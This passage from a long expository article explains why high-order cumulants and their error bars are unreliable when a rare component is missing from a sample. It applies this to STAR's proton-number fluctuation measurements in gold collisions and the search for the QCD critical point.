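| 8 | 10.0 per cent | 13.4 per cent |
| 10 | 10.0 per cent | 15.6 per cent |

The best order is therefore 3, with order 4 almost as good. A component nearer the bulk needs a somewhat higher order because more of the bulk noise must be suppressed, but the spread also does more harm at higher orders. The next table keeps ε = 0.0001 and lists the best order for several relative offsets.

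| Relative offset r | Best order | Rare draws needed for a 10 per cent error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | about 2,750 |
| 5 | 4 | about 240 |
| 10 | 3 | about 115 |
| 20 | 3 | about 102 |

At r = 3, every order needs far more rare draws than the floor of 100. Bulk noise is too large at low orders, and the scatter of the rare draws becomes the main source of error before the bulk noise is negligible. In the proton counts Bzdak and Koch used to test the formula, the small component has a larger weight, about one in 300, which makes the high orders far easier to measure.

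### A thousand draws, ten thousand, a million

The relative error does not show how the estimates are distributed, and in small samples the distribution is unusual. The table gives the chance that a sample contains no rare draws or exactly one, and how much each rare draw adds to k₄.

| Draws N | Expected rare draws | Samples with none | Samples with one | Each adds about | Relative error of k₄ |
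|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.5 per cent | 9.0 per cent | 10 | 342 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 | 36.8 per cent | 36.8 per cent | 1 | 108 per cent |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 0.1 | 34 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically none | practically none | 0.01 | 10.8 per cent |

Suppose a hundred laboratories take 1,000 draws each. About 90 of them find no rare draws and report a k₄ of roughly 0, with a scatter of 0.15 due to the bulk. About nine find one rare draw and report roughly 10. Perhaps one finds two rare draws and reports 20. Fewer than one in a hundred will get an estimate between 0.5 and 1.5, although the true value is 1.

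The estimator is still unbiased. A 9.05 per cent chance of 10, a 0.45 per cent chance of 20, and a small contribution from three or more rare draws give an expected value of 1. Speed also proves that a k-statistic converges to the true cumulant as the sample grows, but N = 1,000 is too small for that to help much.

A sample of 10,000 draws can give the correct answer. The 37 per cent of samples with exactly one rare draw give an estimate of about 1, which falls between 0.6 and 1.4 if that draw is within one standard deviation of 10. Another 37 per cent give 0, and the remaining 26 per cent give 2 or more. With a million draws, there are usually between 90 and 110 rare ones, and the estimate is usually between 0.9 and 1.1. Reducing the error to 1 per cent would take about 117 million draws.

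Samples without a rare draw give no hint that anything is missing. *Critical moment definition and estimation, for finite size observation* (2011) defines, for variables like the lognormal, a critical order up to which a sample of given size can estimate moments correctly. A rough limit for the standard normal follows from the fact that its n-th moment comes mostly from values near √n in size. The largest of 10,000 draws is typically about 3.9 in size, so the sample moments should be usable up to about order 15 at most. This limit is far too optimistic for the mixture, whose sixth moment already comes mostly from values near 10, because 10,000 draws may include none of these.

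### Why the error bars shrink too

A careful laboratory reports an error bar with its estimate, usually computed from the same sample by the delta method or the bootstrap. The STAR experiment's *Cumulants and Correlation Functions of Net-proton, Proton and Antiproton Multiplicity Distributions* (2021) describes these two as the most reliable methods for cumulants and uses the delta method for its results.

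The delta method approximates the estimator by a linear function of the sample moments and calculates the variance of that function. The formula for var(k₄) above is the large-sample result. Bzdak and Koch found that the formula agreed perfectly with the scatter of repeated simulated samples, but they could put in the moments of a known distribution. Experimenters do not know these moments and have to use the sample's moments instead, as Pandav, Mallick and Mohanty (2018) note in *Effect of limited statistics on higher order cumulants measurement*.

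In a sample without rare draws, the sample's eighth cumulant is near 0 instead of 9,873. Only the bulk term survives, and the error bar comes out at √(24/N):

| Draws N | Estimate without a rare draw | Reported error bar | True standard deviation of k₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.15 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 0.05 | 1.08 |

In both rows the error bar is 22 times too small. If neither sample contains a rare draw, the larger one is more misleading, because the true value of 1 is 20 error bars from its estimate, compared with 6 or 7 for the smaller one. More than a third of laboratories with 10,000 draws would reject the true value with a confidence physicists would normally consider overwhelming.

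The bootstrap estimates the error by resampling instead of using the formula. It draws many new samples of size N from the original one, with replacement, computes k₄ for each and takes their scatter as the error. A resample can contain only values from the original, so the bootstrap misses the rare events that the sample misses. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) lists this among the method's failures and says it matters most for higher moments. In climate research, *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) compares the probabilities of an extreme event in two sets of simulations by taking their ratio. If one set contains no instance of the event, neither does any bootstrap data set drawn from it, and the bootstrap cannot give a standard error for the ratio at all.

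If the sample contains one rare draw, both methods work tolerably well. That draw appears zero times in 37 per cent of bootstrap resamples, once in another 37 per cent and more often in the rest. For N = 1,000 the laboratory then reports about 10 ± 10, which is a fair statement of the uncertainty. Users expect an interval of two error bars on either side to cover the true value in 95 per cent of samples, but it therefore does so in only about 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 draws and at most 63 per cent of samples of 10,000.

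The estimate and its error bar also tend to err in the same direction, even in larger samples. When ten rare draws are expected, a sample with only five gives a low estimate and a short error bar. If every rare draw contributed equally to the estimate, a 95 per cent interval would cover the true value about 93 per cent of the time, and nine in ten of the misses would be intervals lying entirely below it.

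This link badly distorts results combined by the usual procedure, which weights each result by the inverse square of its error bar. The plain average of the hundred laboratories with 1,000 draws each is close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Under the usual weighting, a laboratory that reports 0 ± 0.15 has about 4,000 times the weight of one that reports 10 ± 10, and the combined result is 0.00 ± 0.02. Although each estimate is unbiased, the weights depend on the estimates, so the combined result loses nearly all the information about the small component.

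Pandav and colleagues, by contrast, call the bootstrap robust. They tested it on simulated differences of proton and antiproton counts, with no separate rare component. They redrew 10,000 samples from one parent sample of a million events and found that about 68 per cent of the cumulants fell within one error bar, as expected. But because all the redrawn samples came from that parent, this check could not have revealed anything the parent lacked. The result supports the bootstrap for distributions whose tails the sample covers well, but not for the mixture at small Nε.

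Extrapolating the tail is a possible remedy. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) finds that the standard bootstrap fails for heavy-tailed problems at moderate sample sizes, and that extending the tail with a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, improves coverage. The improvement depends on the model being right, and here it would be wrong, because 10,000 draws from the normal bulk give no reason to extend the tail to a separate group at 10.

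Diagnostics that use the sample itself have the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, study a method that estimates averages under one distribution from weighted draws of another, where a few huge weights can have the same effect as the rare draws. They prove that for any tolerance, the estimated variance is likely to fall below it at some sample size that depends on the tolerance alone, however many draws an accurate estimate requires. The sample sizes in the theorem are astronomically large, but in their much smaller simulation the estimated standard deviation also stayed small up to a million draws while the estimate was still wrong.

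Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking what share of the sum comes from its largest term. For the fourth moment of 1,000 draws, a rare draw at 10 makes up 77 per cent of the sum of fourth powers, which is an obvious warning. If the sample contains no rare draw, the largest draw is typically about 3.4 and makes up only 4 per cent, so there is no warning. Chatterjee and Diaconis themselves give a counterexample of this kind, in which the diagnostic fails until the sample includes a single heavy point among many.

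Taking the error bar from a stated hypothesis instead of from the sample does work. Bzdak and Koch propose doing this for their own model by assuming the mixture, simulating many experiments of the same size and checking whether the measured value is typical. Under the hypothesis ε = 0.0001 and Δ = 10, 37 per cent of samples of 10,000 draws give a k₄ near 0, so such a value is unremarkable. The method requires a hypothesis specific enough to simulate.

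### Counting the rare draws directly

If the estimate is little more than the number of rare draws times Δⁿ/N, we could count those draws instead. In the example, a threshold at 6 separates the groups almost perfectly. In a million draws, we expect 0.001 bulk draws above it and 0.003 rare draws below it.

The relative error of this count equals the floor, which is 10 per cent for a million draws, compared with 10.8 per cent for k₄. The count is slightly more accurate and much simpler, but it still needs many draws when events are very rare. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, note that the number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy is proportional to 1/p for an event of probability p.

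No other method can do much better when the groups are this far apart. Bee and Santi (2026) explain why in *A multivariate unsupervised lognormal-GPD mixture for dependent losses*, a study of insurance claims. They express the information about a mixture as the information one would have if every draw were labelled with its group, minus the information lost because the labels are missing. When the groups don't overlap, nothing is lost, because each draw's value identifies its group. The best estimate of a group's weight is then the share of draws that belong to it.

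The comparison so far is a little unfair to k₄, because the count estimates only ε, and calculating a cumulant also requires the offset Δ. A laboratory that does not know Δ can estimate it by averaging the draws above the threshold. The cumulant uses the n-th power of this average, whose error brings the squared relative error of the product εΔⁿ to (1 + n²/r²)/(Nε). At order 4 the relative error is 10.8 per cent, the same as for k₄. At order 10 it is 14.1 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent for k₁₀.

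When the count is zero, it has a clear advantage over k₄ because established intervals exist for that case. The simplest error bar for a proportion collapses, just like the one for k₄. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show this for tests of language models, where a model may answer every question in a small set correctly and receive an error bar of zero. They recommend using the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a simple Bayesian interval instead. Both kept close to their nominal coverage in simulations where the bootstrap did not.

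For 0 rare draws in 10,000, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.00038, which includes the true weight of 0.0001. If the offset is 10, κ₄ could then be as high as 3.8. For 0 in 1,000, it could be as high as about 37. These ranges describe what the laboratory knows much better than 0 ± 0.05 and 0 ± 0.15 do.

The conversion requires an assumed offset. A component with weight one in a million at offset 100 would add 100 to κ₄, but a sample of 10,000 draws would contain none from it 99 times in 100. Without some limit on how far away a rare draw can be, a finite sample cannot give an upper limit on κ₄.

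High cumulants compare better with counting when the groups overlap and no threshold separates them, but a moderate overlap is not enough to make them more accurate. With ε = 0.001, r = 3 and 100,000 draws, about 100 draws are rare, and 31 of these exceed a threshold of 3.5, along with 23 bulk draws. If the bulk is known well enough to subtract its 23 draws, the count has a relative error of 24 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the k-statistic k₄. Both are far above the floor of 10 per cent.

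With r = 1 and ε = 0.01 the order reverses, and k₃ needs fewer draws than counting above a threshold, provided that the laboratory has to estimate the mean and variance of the bulk from the same data. To count, it can set its threshold 2.7 sample standard deviations above the sample mean, which is about the best choice, and subtract the number of draws that a normal distribution would put above it. A 10 per cent error then takes about 12 million draws. With k₃ it takes about 6 million, because a normal bulk contributes nothing to κ₃ whatever its mean and variance. Both methods need a lot of data, since even 6 million draws include 60,000 rare ones. A laboratory that knew the bulk's mean exactly could use the ordinary sample mean and would need only a million draws. The best possible test weights each draw by how much more likely it is under one group than under the other, and it makes better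 use of overlapping groups than a threshold or any single cumulant.

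## Proton counts in gold collisions

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven collides gold nuclei, and the STAR detector records the particles that come out. For every collision, or event, the experimenters count the protons emitted within a fixed range of directions and momenta. In nearly head-on collisions at 7.7 GeV per pair of nucleons, the lowest energy of the normal collider runs, the average count is about 40. In 2018 the factorial cumulants of this count looked very much like those of a mixture with one small component.

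### Why a second kind of collision would matter

At high enough temperatures, protons and neutrons dissolve into quarks and gluons. Calculations from quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, show that this change is gradual when matter and antimatter are nearly in balance. Many models predict that it becomes a first-order transition, abrupt like the boiling of water, when matter heavily outweighs antimatter. The line of such transitions would end at a critical point. Nobody has established that either the first-order transition or the critical point exists. Lower collision energies give a larger excess of matter, so STAR has scanned energies from 200 GeV down to 3 GeV.

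The theory concerns all baryons, the family that includes protons and neutrons, but STAR cannot detect neutrons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Search for the QCD Critical Point in High Energy Nuclear Collisions* why protons can serve as a proxy. Late in the collision, reactions with pions turn protons into neutrons and back so often that it is practically random whether a particle ends up as a proton or a neutron.

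The hot matter from a collision contains only a few hundred baryons, so it may be mostly dense in one event and mostly dilute in the next, rather than holding both phases side by side as a kettle holds water and steam. Bzdak and colleagues illustrate this with a small fixed volume of van der Waals gas, the standard simple model of a fluid that boils. Close to the transition, the distribution of the particle number has two peaks. Further away, one peak shrinks to a shoulder on the other, and the distribution becomes a mixture with one small component. A real collision may end too quickly for droplets to form, but a faster kind of phase separation could still occur.

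The two phases have to occur in different events. If both contributed protons to every event, the count would be a sum instead of a mixture, and two ordinary sources could not produce large factorial cumulants.

### The 2018 model

STAR ranks collisions by the number of charged particles other than protons and antiprotons, and the top 5 per cent are the most nearly head-on. At 7.7 GeV, preliminary data for these collisions gave C₃ = −10 ± 2.5 and C₄ = 170 ± 45. Conventional effects, such as the limited supply of baryons and variation in the number of nucleons that collide, would give a C₄ about a thousand times smaller.

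Bzdak and colleagues model the main class of events with a binomial distribution, to account for the limited number of baryons, and the second class with a Poisson distribution. The binomial has 350 trials and a success probability of 0.114. Fitting the mean, C₃ and C₄ gave the second class a weight ε of 0.0033 and a mean of 25.3 protons, 14.7 fewer than the mean of the main class. In the notation used here, Δ is −14.7, so the factorial cumulants should alternate in sign from order 3 on.

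The table compares the preliminary data with the main class alone, the full mixture, and the earlier rival distribution, which has the same first four factorial cumulants as the data.

| Order | Preliminary data | Main class alone | Both classes | Rival distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.6 | −3.85 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | 1.0 | −10 | −10 |
| 4 | 170 | −0.4 | 170 | 170 |
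| 5 | | 0.2 | −2,645 | −200 |
| 6 | | −0.1 | 40,900 | 4,220 |

The second class changes C₂ by only 0.7 but dominates the cumulants from order 3 on. Bzdak and colleagues did not see the mismatch at order 2 as a problem, because variation in the number of participating nucleons adds 2 or 3 to C₂ and little to C₃ and C₄.

The rival distribution's C₅ and C₆ follow from its lower-order cumulants. For example, its C₅ is −10·C₂·C₃, which is −200. A large C₄ therefore implies a C₆ in the tens of thousands only if the large C₄ comes from a separate group of events.

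The fit depends heavily on the two measured values. By the simple rule, Δ is C₄/C₃ and ε is C₃⁴/C₄³, which gives −17 and 0.002. The full fit differs because the binomial distribution is narrower than a Poisson distribution with the same mean. But the fourth and third powers still magnify the measurement errors, and if the errors on C₃ and C₄ are independent, the weight is uncertain by a factor of about 3.5. Bzdak and colleagues repeated the fit with C₄ moved by 40 in each direction:

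| C₄ | Weight | Offset | C₅ | C₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.0078 | −10.9 | −1,546 | 17,970 |
| 170 | 0.0033 | −14.7 | −2,645 | 40,900 |
| 210 | 0.0017 | −18.4 | −4,030 | 77,229 |

The predicted C₆ thus varies by a factor of four as C₄ varies within about one error bar. The alternating signs are a more robust prediction than the sizes.

In the model, counting protons in a wider slice of the collision increases the means of both classes and the distance between them by the same factor, while the weight stays the same. Cₙ should then grow as the n-th power of the mean count. STAR's preliminary data were consistent with this, which supported the model, though other distributions can scale in the same way.

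### Less exciting explanations

A second class of events could have causes other than a second phase of matter. The most obvious possibility is that STAR mistook some glancing collisions for head-on ones. A glancing collision yields few protons, but it would also have to produce an unusually large number of other particles to enter the top 5 per cent, and Bzdak and colleagues found this hard to imagine as a physical effect. Some of the missing protons could instead be bound in deuterons, in which case events with few protons should contain many deuterons. The detector may also have worked less well during some events.

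Pile-up, in which the detector records two collisions as one, is another possible source. *Search for the QCD Critical Point in High Energy Nuclear Collisions* (2022), an earlier review with the same title, models it with the same mixture formula. STAR removes most pile-up by comparing data from its slow tracking chamber with data from a much faster timing detector, which records fewer of the stray tracks.

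The sample contained about 150,000 head-on events, so the fitted weight implies roughly 500 in the second class. Bzdak and colleagues suggested inspecting the events with few protons individually and testing their elliptic flow, an unevenness in the directions of the emitted particles that is stronger in glancing collisions. If these events had as much flow as glancing collisions with the same proton count, they would probably be glancing collisions misclassified as head-on. The result would need careful interpretation, because the head-on events with the fewest protons also had more flow than average in simulated collisions without a second class.

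Bzdak and Koch add that a flaw in the detector or in the ranking should also appear at 19.6 GeV, where the higher factorial cumulants were consistent with zero. This is a reasonable argument against a flaw common to all energies, but not against one confined to the 7.7 GeV run.

### Is the mixture "statistics friendly"?

Estimating high-order cumulants usually requires very large samples. Bzdak and Koch claim that this mixture is an exception, which they call "statistics friendly". They simulated many experiments with 144,393 events each, the size of the STAR sample, and divided the scatter in the estimates of each factorial cumulant by its true value. For orders 2 to 9, these relative errors were 0.036, 0.16, 0.13, 0.14, 0.18, 0.26, 0.42 and 0.91.

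The two-term error formula explains most of this. A sample of 144,393 events contains about 480 from the second class, so the floor 1/√(Nε) is 0.046. The noise of the main class at order 4 is √(4!·40⁴/N), or 20.6, which is 12 per cent of 170. Together the two terms give 0.13, as in the simulation. The next table extends the comparison to other orders. Its last column also allows for the scatter of counts within the second class (standard deviation 5) and calculates the main class's noise from the variance of the count, 36, instead of its mean, 40.

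| Order | True Cₙ | Simulated error | Two-term formula | With spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 170 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 5 | −2,645 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 40,900 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 7 | −615,000 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 8.5 million | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 9 | −91 million | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The table starts at order 3 because C₂ comes mostly from the main class. Above order 5 the two-term formula underestimates the error, and the spread of the second class accounts for nearly all the difference. This is consistent with Bzdak and Koch's figures, in which the error of the main class alone is about 95 per cent of the total error at order 2 but only about 20 per cent at order 9.

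"Friendly" refers to the relative error, which is small mainly because the cumulants are so large. For the main class alone, C₄ is −0.4 with an error of about 16, so it can't be measured with this sample. Adding the second class raises the error slightly and the magnitude of C₄ several hundredfold. The relative error can also be small without a rare component. In the same paper, a count that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 80 has a relative error below 5 per cent at every order up to 9.

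Bzdak and Koch also write that a mixture remains friendly when the second class is tiny, as long as the offset is large enough. This is true only if the sample contains many events from that class. If the class had a weight of one in 100,000, their sample would contain one or two such events, and the relative error would be at least 80 per cent at any offset.

### The protons the detector misses

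The errors above are for a detector that detects every proton, but STAR detects only about 65 per cent. If each proton has the same independent chance of detection, Cₙ is multiplied by 0.65ⁿ, so C₆ falls from 40,900 to 3,085. The shoulder in the distribution also becomes almost invisible. Bzdak and Koch's simulated relative errors for orders 2 to 9 rise to 0.056, 0.29, 0.27, 0.31, 0.41, 0.61, 1.06 and 2.55.

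Experimenters correct for the missing protons, in the simplest case by dividing the measured Cₙ by 0.65ⁿ. This restores the value but enlarges the error by the same factor, so the relative error after the correction is still 0.41 at order 6. The larger set of errors therefore applies to real data. At order 4 it implies an error of 46, close to the ±45 of the preliminary measurement.

In *The QCD phase diagram and statistics friendly distributions* (2021), Koch, Bzdak and colleagues argued that the existing data could test the model "right now". They had good reason to want cumulants of more orders, because a distribution reconstructed from the mixture's first four factorial cumulants looks quite different from the mixture, while one reconstructed from six is close to it and one from eight is almost identical.

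It is less clear whether the sample was large enough. If there is no second class and the main class produces only noise, the error formula with 65 per cent detection gives corrected errors of about 49 at order 4, 860 at order 5 and 16,500 at order 6. The model's values of 170, −2,645 and 40,900 are then 3.5, 3.1 and 2.5 errors from zero. Higher orders help to tell one shape from another, but here they make the presence of a second class less certain, because the noise grows faster than the signal.

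The signs alone are weak evidence. Koch and colleagues calculate that a single binomial distribution would give the right signs at orders 3 to 6 in about 4 per cent of samples of this size, close to the 6 per cent chance that four coin tosses match a given pattern. Values as large as those predicted would be much stronger evidence, because they consider such values practically impossible for a binomial distribution.

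### Why ordinary cumulants do worse

The sixth ordinary cumulant is a sum of factorial ones:

κ₆ = C₁ + 31C₂ + 90C₃ + 65C₄ + 15C₅ + C₆.

Because the signs alternate, the largest terms in κ₆ largely cancel. With every proton detected, 15C₅ is about −39,700 and C₆ is 40,900, but κ₆ is about 11,300. With 65 per cent detection, the last three terms are about 1,970, −4,600 and 3,080, and κ₆ is about 180. Bzdak and Koch found that κₙ and Cₙ have similar absolute errors. The relative error of κ₆ is therefore several times that of C₆ with full detection and well over ten times with 65 per cent detection.

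The cancellation occurs because a Poisson distribution with a lower mean is also narrower, and in an ordinary cumulant of even order, the second class's smaller spread counteracts the effect of its lower mean. If the second class had a higher mean than the main one, it would be wider, all the terms would be positive, and κ₆ would be larger than C₆.

The second class's contribution first exceeds the main class's in magnitude at order 3 in the factorial cumulants, but at order 4 in the ordinary cumulants. The second class changes the ordinary κ₃ by about −9, while the main class contributes 27.

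### Why the pattern breaks at order 10

Each factorial cumulant from order 4 to order 9 is between 10 and 17 times the previous one, with the opposite sign. The ratios shrink slowly in magnitude from −17 for C₄/C₃ to −13.9 for C₈/C₇, and then more quickly to −10.7 for C₉/C₈. The next ratio, C₁₀/C₉, is +0.72.

As shown earlier, the rule ε·Δⁿ fails near order 1 + log₂(1/ε). For a weight of 0.0033 this is 9.2, so C₁₀ is negative, while the rule gives a positive value. A larger sample would reduce the error on C₁₀ but would not make it positive. Someone who found a negative C₁₀ in real data could easily take it for evidence against a second class, even though the two-class model produces it.

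### The first-phase results

STAR first tested the model on the events it was made for, the top 5 per cent at 7.7 GeV. *Collision energy dependence of C5 and C6 of net-proton distributions at RHIC-STAR* (Pandav, 2021) reported C₅ and C₆ for these events and compared them with a mixture fitted to the first four cumulants. C₅ was negative and agreed with the model. C₆ was 1.8 standard errors from the prediction and consistent with zero. With errors of the size estimated above, these results are compatible with either one or two classes of events.

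The published analysis covers the top 40 per cent of collisions, which gives larger samples. Aboona, Adam and colleagues (2023), in *Beam Energy Dependence of Fifth and Sixth-Order Net-proton Number Fluctuations*, found these results:

| Energy (GeV) | Events (millions) | Factorial cumulants of orders 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 140 | agree with a simulation without a phase transition |
| 7.7 | 3 | C₄ large and positive, C₅ negative, both with large errors |
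| 11.5, 14.5, 19.6, 27, 39 | 6.6, 20, 15, 30, 86 | close to zero, no significant change of sign |
| 54.4 | 550 | signs change, at 2.5 to 3 standard errors |
| 62.4, 200 | 47, 900 | close to zero, no significant change of sign |

They concluded that the data above 7.7 GeV do not support a mixture. The result at 54.4 GeV, from the paper's 2022 preprint, is an oddity. A mixture fitted to the lower orders at that energy does not reproduce the pattern, and one deviation of this size among ten energies is not very surprising.

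At 7.7 GeV the only sign of a second class came from the smallest sample. The preprint's supplement also reports that when STAR fitted orders 1, 3 and 4 at this energy, as Bzdak and colleagues had done, it obtained a weight above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The team then replaced order 3 with order 2 and found that both fits predicted alternating signs and similar values of C₅ and C₆. But Bzdak and colleagues had advised against using order 2, since it comes mostly from the main class. Agreement at orders 5 and 6 is weak evidence for a second class if fitting the lower orders requires an impossible weight.

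According to *Impact of Limited Statistics on the Measured Hyper-Order Cumulants of Net-Proton Distributions* (2024), the first-phase samples at 7.7, 11.5 and 14.5 GeV were too small to measure ordinary cumulants of orders 5 and 6 reliably.

### The second phase

STAR improved its detector for the second phase and collected far more data, including 45 million usable events at 7.7 GeV, fifteen times as many as in the first phase. If the 2018 weight were correct, the top 5 per cent would now contain more than 7,000 events of the second class.

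The fourth order was settled first. The 2018 values of C₁ to C₄ correspond to an ordinary κ₄ of 136 and a κ₂ of 38, which gives a ratio of 3.6, compared with 1 for a Poisson count. *Precision Measurement of (Net-)proton Number Fluctuations in Au+Au Collisions at RHIC* (2025) reports that the ratio in the top 5 per cent is below 1 at every energy from 7.7 to 27 GeV. With C₂ and C₃ as they were in 2018, a ratio below 1 would require C₄ to be less than 72. The large fourth-order signal on which the model rested has therefore disappeared. Even so, the final first-phase ratio at 7.7 GeV differs from the new one by only one standard error, because the old error was so large.

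STAR reported orders 5 and 6 in December 2025 in *Measurement of Fifth- and Sixth-Order Fluctuations of (Net-)proton Number* (2025), which *Physical Review C* published in May 2026. For the top 40 per cent of collisions, C₄, C₅ and C₆ fluctuate around zero as the energy changes. Their size seems to grow with the order, though the significance is marginal, and their signs do not alternate within the errors. STAR finds no evidence of two components. A simulation without a phase transition shows the same trends.

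STAR also refitted the mixture to the new values up to order 4, and the refitted model has no alternating signs either. This agreement does not support the model, because its free parameters adjust to the lower orders, and when these contain no clear signal, the model predicts none at orders 5 and 6. The new data contradict only the second class of 2018, with its particular weight and offset.

This test has a gap because the 2018 model describes the top 5 per cent, while the new C₅ and C₆ are averages over the top 40 per cent. If the second class existed only in the most head-on collisions, averaging would dilute its contribution eightfold, to about −330 at order 5 and 5,100 at order 6. The statistical errors of these averages should be at most about 80 and 1,500, according to the error formula with 65 per cent detection. The diluted signal would still be more than three statistical errors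 from zero, although systematic errors would reduce its significance.

### How large a second class could remain

STAR gives no upper limit on the weight of a second class, and any such limit would depend on the offset. The top 5 per cent at 7.7 GeV should now contain about 2.25 million events, for which the error formula gives a statistical error of about 12 in the corrected C₄. As a rough guide, a second class that changes C₄ by less than twice this error would be hard to detect.

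| Distance below the main class | Weight that changes C₄ by two errors | Events in the second class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 protons | 4 per cent | 90,000 |
| 14.7 protons | 0.05 per cent | 1,200 |
| 30 protons | 0.003 per cent | 70 |

At the 2018 offset, a second class about a sixth as common as the original one could still be present. These figures are a little optimistic because they leave out systematic errors and the uncertainty in the main class's own C₄. C₂ would be better for detecting a class only 5 protons away, since 4 per cent of the events at that distance would add about 1 to C₂, many times its statistical error. However, it is difficult to know the main class's C₂ well enough to subtract it.

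STAR estimates its errors at orders 5 and 6 by the bootstrap, which should work for a class with hundreds or thousands of events in the sample but would be unreliable for a class with only a few, as in the constructed example.

In the second-phase data, κ₄/κ₂ for head-on collisions has a dip near 19.6 GeV that simple models fail to explain. The value there is about 2 standard errors below a fluid-dynamics calculation without a critical point, and about 5 standard errors below the value measured in glancing collisions. But the factorial cumulants deviate most clearly at order 2 and least clearly at order 4. A rare, distant class of events would tend to stand out more at orders 3 and 4 than at order 2, so the 2018 kind of mixture is a poor candidate for the cause of the dip.

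Below 7.7 GeV the question is still open. STAR has measured orders 5 and 6 at 3 GeV. Zhang and colleagues show preliminary results up to order 4 for energies from 3 to 3.9 GeV, and final results up to 4.5 GeV are still to come. They warn that these collisions produce fewer charged particles, so STAR can rank them by size less precisely. Each class then mixes larger and smaller collisions, which alone can raise the cumulants. Two new experiments, CBM in Germany and MPD in Russia, should be ready to take data around the end of 2028 and will together cover energies from 2 to 11.2 GeV.

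## A sixth cumulant that turns negative in short samples

In STAR's first-phase data, the ratio κ₆/κ₂ for net protons (protons minus antiprotons) was negative and became more negative as the collision energy fell. *Impact of Limited Statistics on the Measured Hyper-Order Cumulants of Net-Proton Distributions* (Lizhu Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that simulated collisions with no phase transition and no second class of events give much the same pattern when the samples are as small as STAR's.

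### Why the sign mattered

Lattice QCD, which solves the equations of QCD numerically on a grid of points, predicts a negative κ₆/κ₂ for baryons where the transition between nuclear matter and quarks and gluons is gradual. Simple models of a gas of ordinary particles give a positive ratio. A negative ratio could therefore be direct evidence of the gradual transition, which nobody had observed.

In *Measurement of the sixth-order cumulant of net-proton multiplicity distributions*, Abdallah, Adam and colleagues (2021) made the first measurement, using about 280, 520 and 900 million events at 27, 54.4 and 200 GeV respectively. The ratios were near zero at the two lower energies. At 200 GeV the ratio became steadily more negative from glancing to head-on collisions, and the team concluded that the data seem to favour a gradual transition. Aboona and colleagues then extended the measurement to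 lower energies and found the falling trend, although no single ratio was more than 1.7 standard errors from zero.

### One event at 60

The simplest model treats the numbers of protons and antiprotons as independent Poisson counts, so their difference has a Skellam distribution. Subtracting the antiprotons multiplies their n-th cumulant by (−1)ⁿ, so every even cumulant of the difference is the sum of the two means and every odd one is the mean of the difference. Both κ₆/κ₂ and κ₅/κ₁ therefore equal 1.

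Chen's team used means of 31.217 protons and 0.963 antiprotons, which STAR had measured in the most head-on collisions at 11.5 GeV. The net-proton number then has a mean of 30.25, and its even cumulants are all 32.18. The team expected six or seven events in a million to have a net-proton number of 58 or more. These events contribute about 0.0004 to the mean.

One extra event at 60 lies about 30 above the mean, so it adds 30⁶/10⁶, or 729, to the sample's sixth central moment, the first term in the formula for κ₆. The other terms cancel about half of this, leaving a net increase of about 340. This is ten times the true κ₆ and raises κ₆/κ₂ by about 11.

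Missing events have the opposite effect. The 2024 paper cuts off the exact distribution above some maximum and recalculates the ratio. With the maximum at 70, the ratio stays close to 1. A maximum of 65 removes about one event in 40 million, enough to bring the ratio slightly below zero. At 60, the cut removes about one event in a million and the ratio falls to about −16.

Chen's team also generated 30 samples of a million events and deleted one event above 58 from each, and the ratio fell every time. Deleting an event at 59 lowers the ratio by about 8, and deleting one at 60 lowers it by about 11. An experiment could easily lose such an event, for example through a detector fault or a cut meant to remove pile-up.

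### Smaller samples, lower averages

Larger collisions produce more protons, so variation in collision size would itself raise the cumulants if STAR calculated them from all its events at once. STAR therefore sorts events by the number of other charged particles, calculates κ₆ separately for each number, and averages the results, weighting each bin by its number of events. A sample of several million events can then leave only tens of thousands in a bin.

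To imitate the procedure, Chen's team used UrQMD, a program that simulates collisions between nuclei without a phase transition. They generated 96 million events in the top 40 per cent of collisions at 11.5 GeV and divided them first into 19 samples of 5 million, then into 96 samples of 1 million. The average κ₆/κ₂ was negative for both sample sizes, and significantly lower for the smaller one. Poisson counts with the same means in each bin gave almost the same averages, so the details of how UrQMD produces protons had little effect on the result.

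The Poisson simulations are fast enough to repeat a thousand times at each sample size. The true ratio is 1, but the average κ₆/κ₂ was clearly negative below 2×10⁷ events, close to zero at 10⁸ and still under 1 at 2×10⁸. The average κ₅/κ₁ was negative only below about 3×10⁶ events and approached 1 above 5×10⁷.

The 2024 paper attributes the low values to tails that small samples fail to cover, and says that the bins make this worse. This explanation combines two effects that need different remedies. An unbiased estimator would have the correct average at every sample size, because the few samples with too many tail events would offset the many with too few. The change in the average with sample size must therefore come from bias. Missing tail events explain why a typical sample can fall below the average.

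### Bias from many small bins

The bias arises because the plug-in formula for κ₆ subtracts products of sample moments, such as 15m₄m₂. Both factors come from the same events and tend to be too high or too low together, so the average of the product differs from the product of the averages. For a nearly normal count, the resulting bias in κ₆ is about

−60κ₂³/n

where n is the number of events. With the corrections for Poisson counts, the bias in κ₆/κ₂ for the head-on collisions above is about −74,000/n. It is only −0.07 for a million events analysed together, but −7.4 if they are divided into 100 equal bins. Each bin has 100 times the bias of the whole sample, and averaging the bins does not reduce it.

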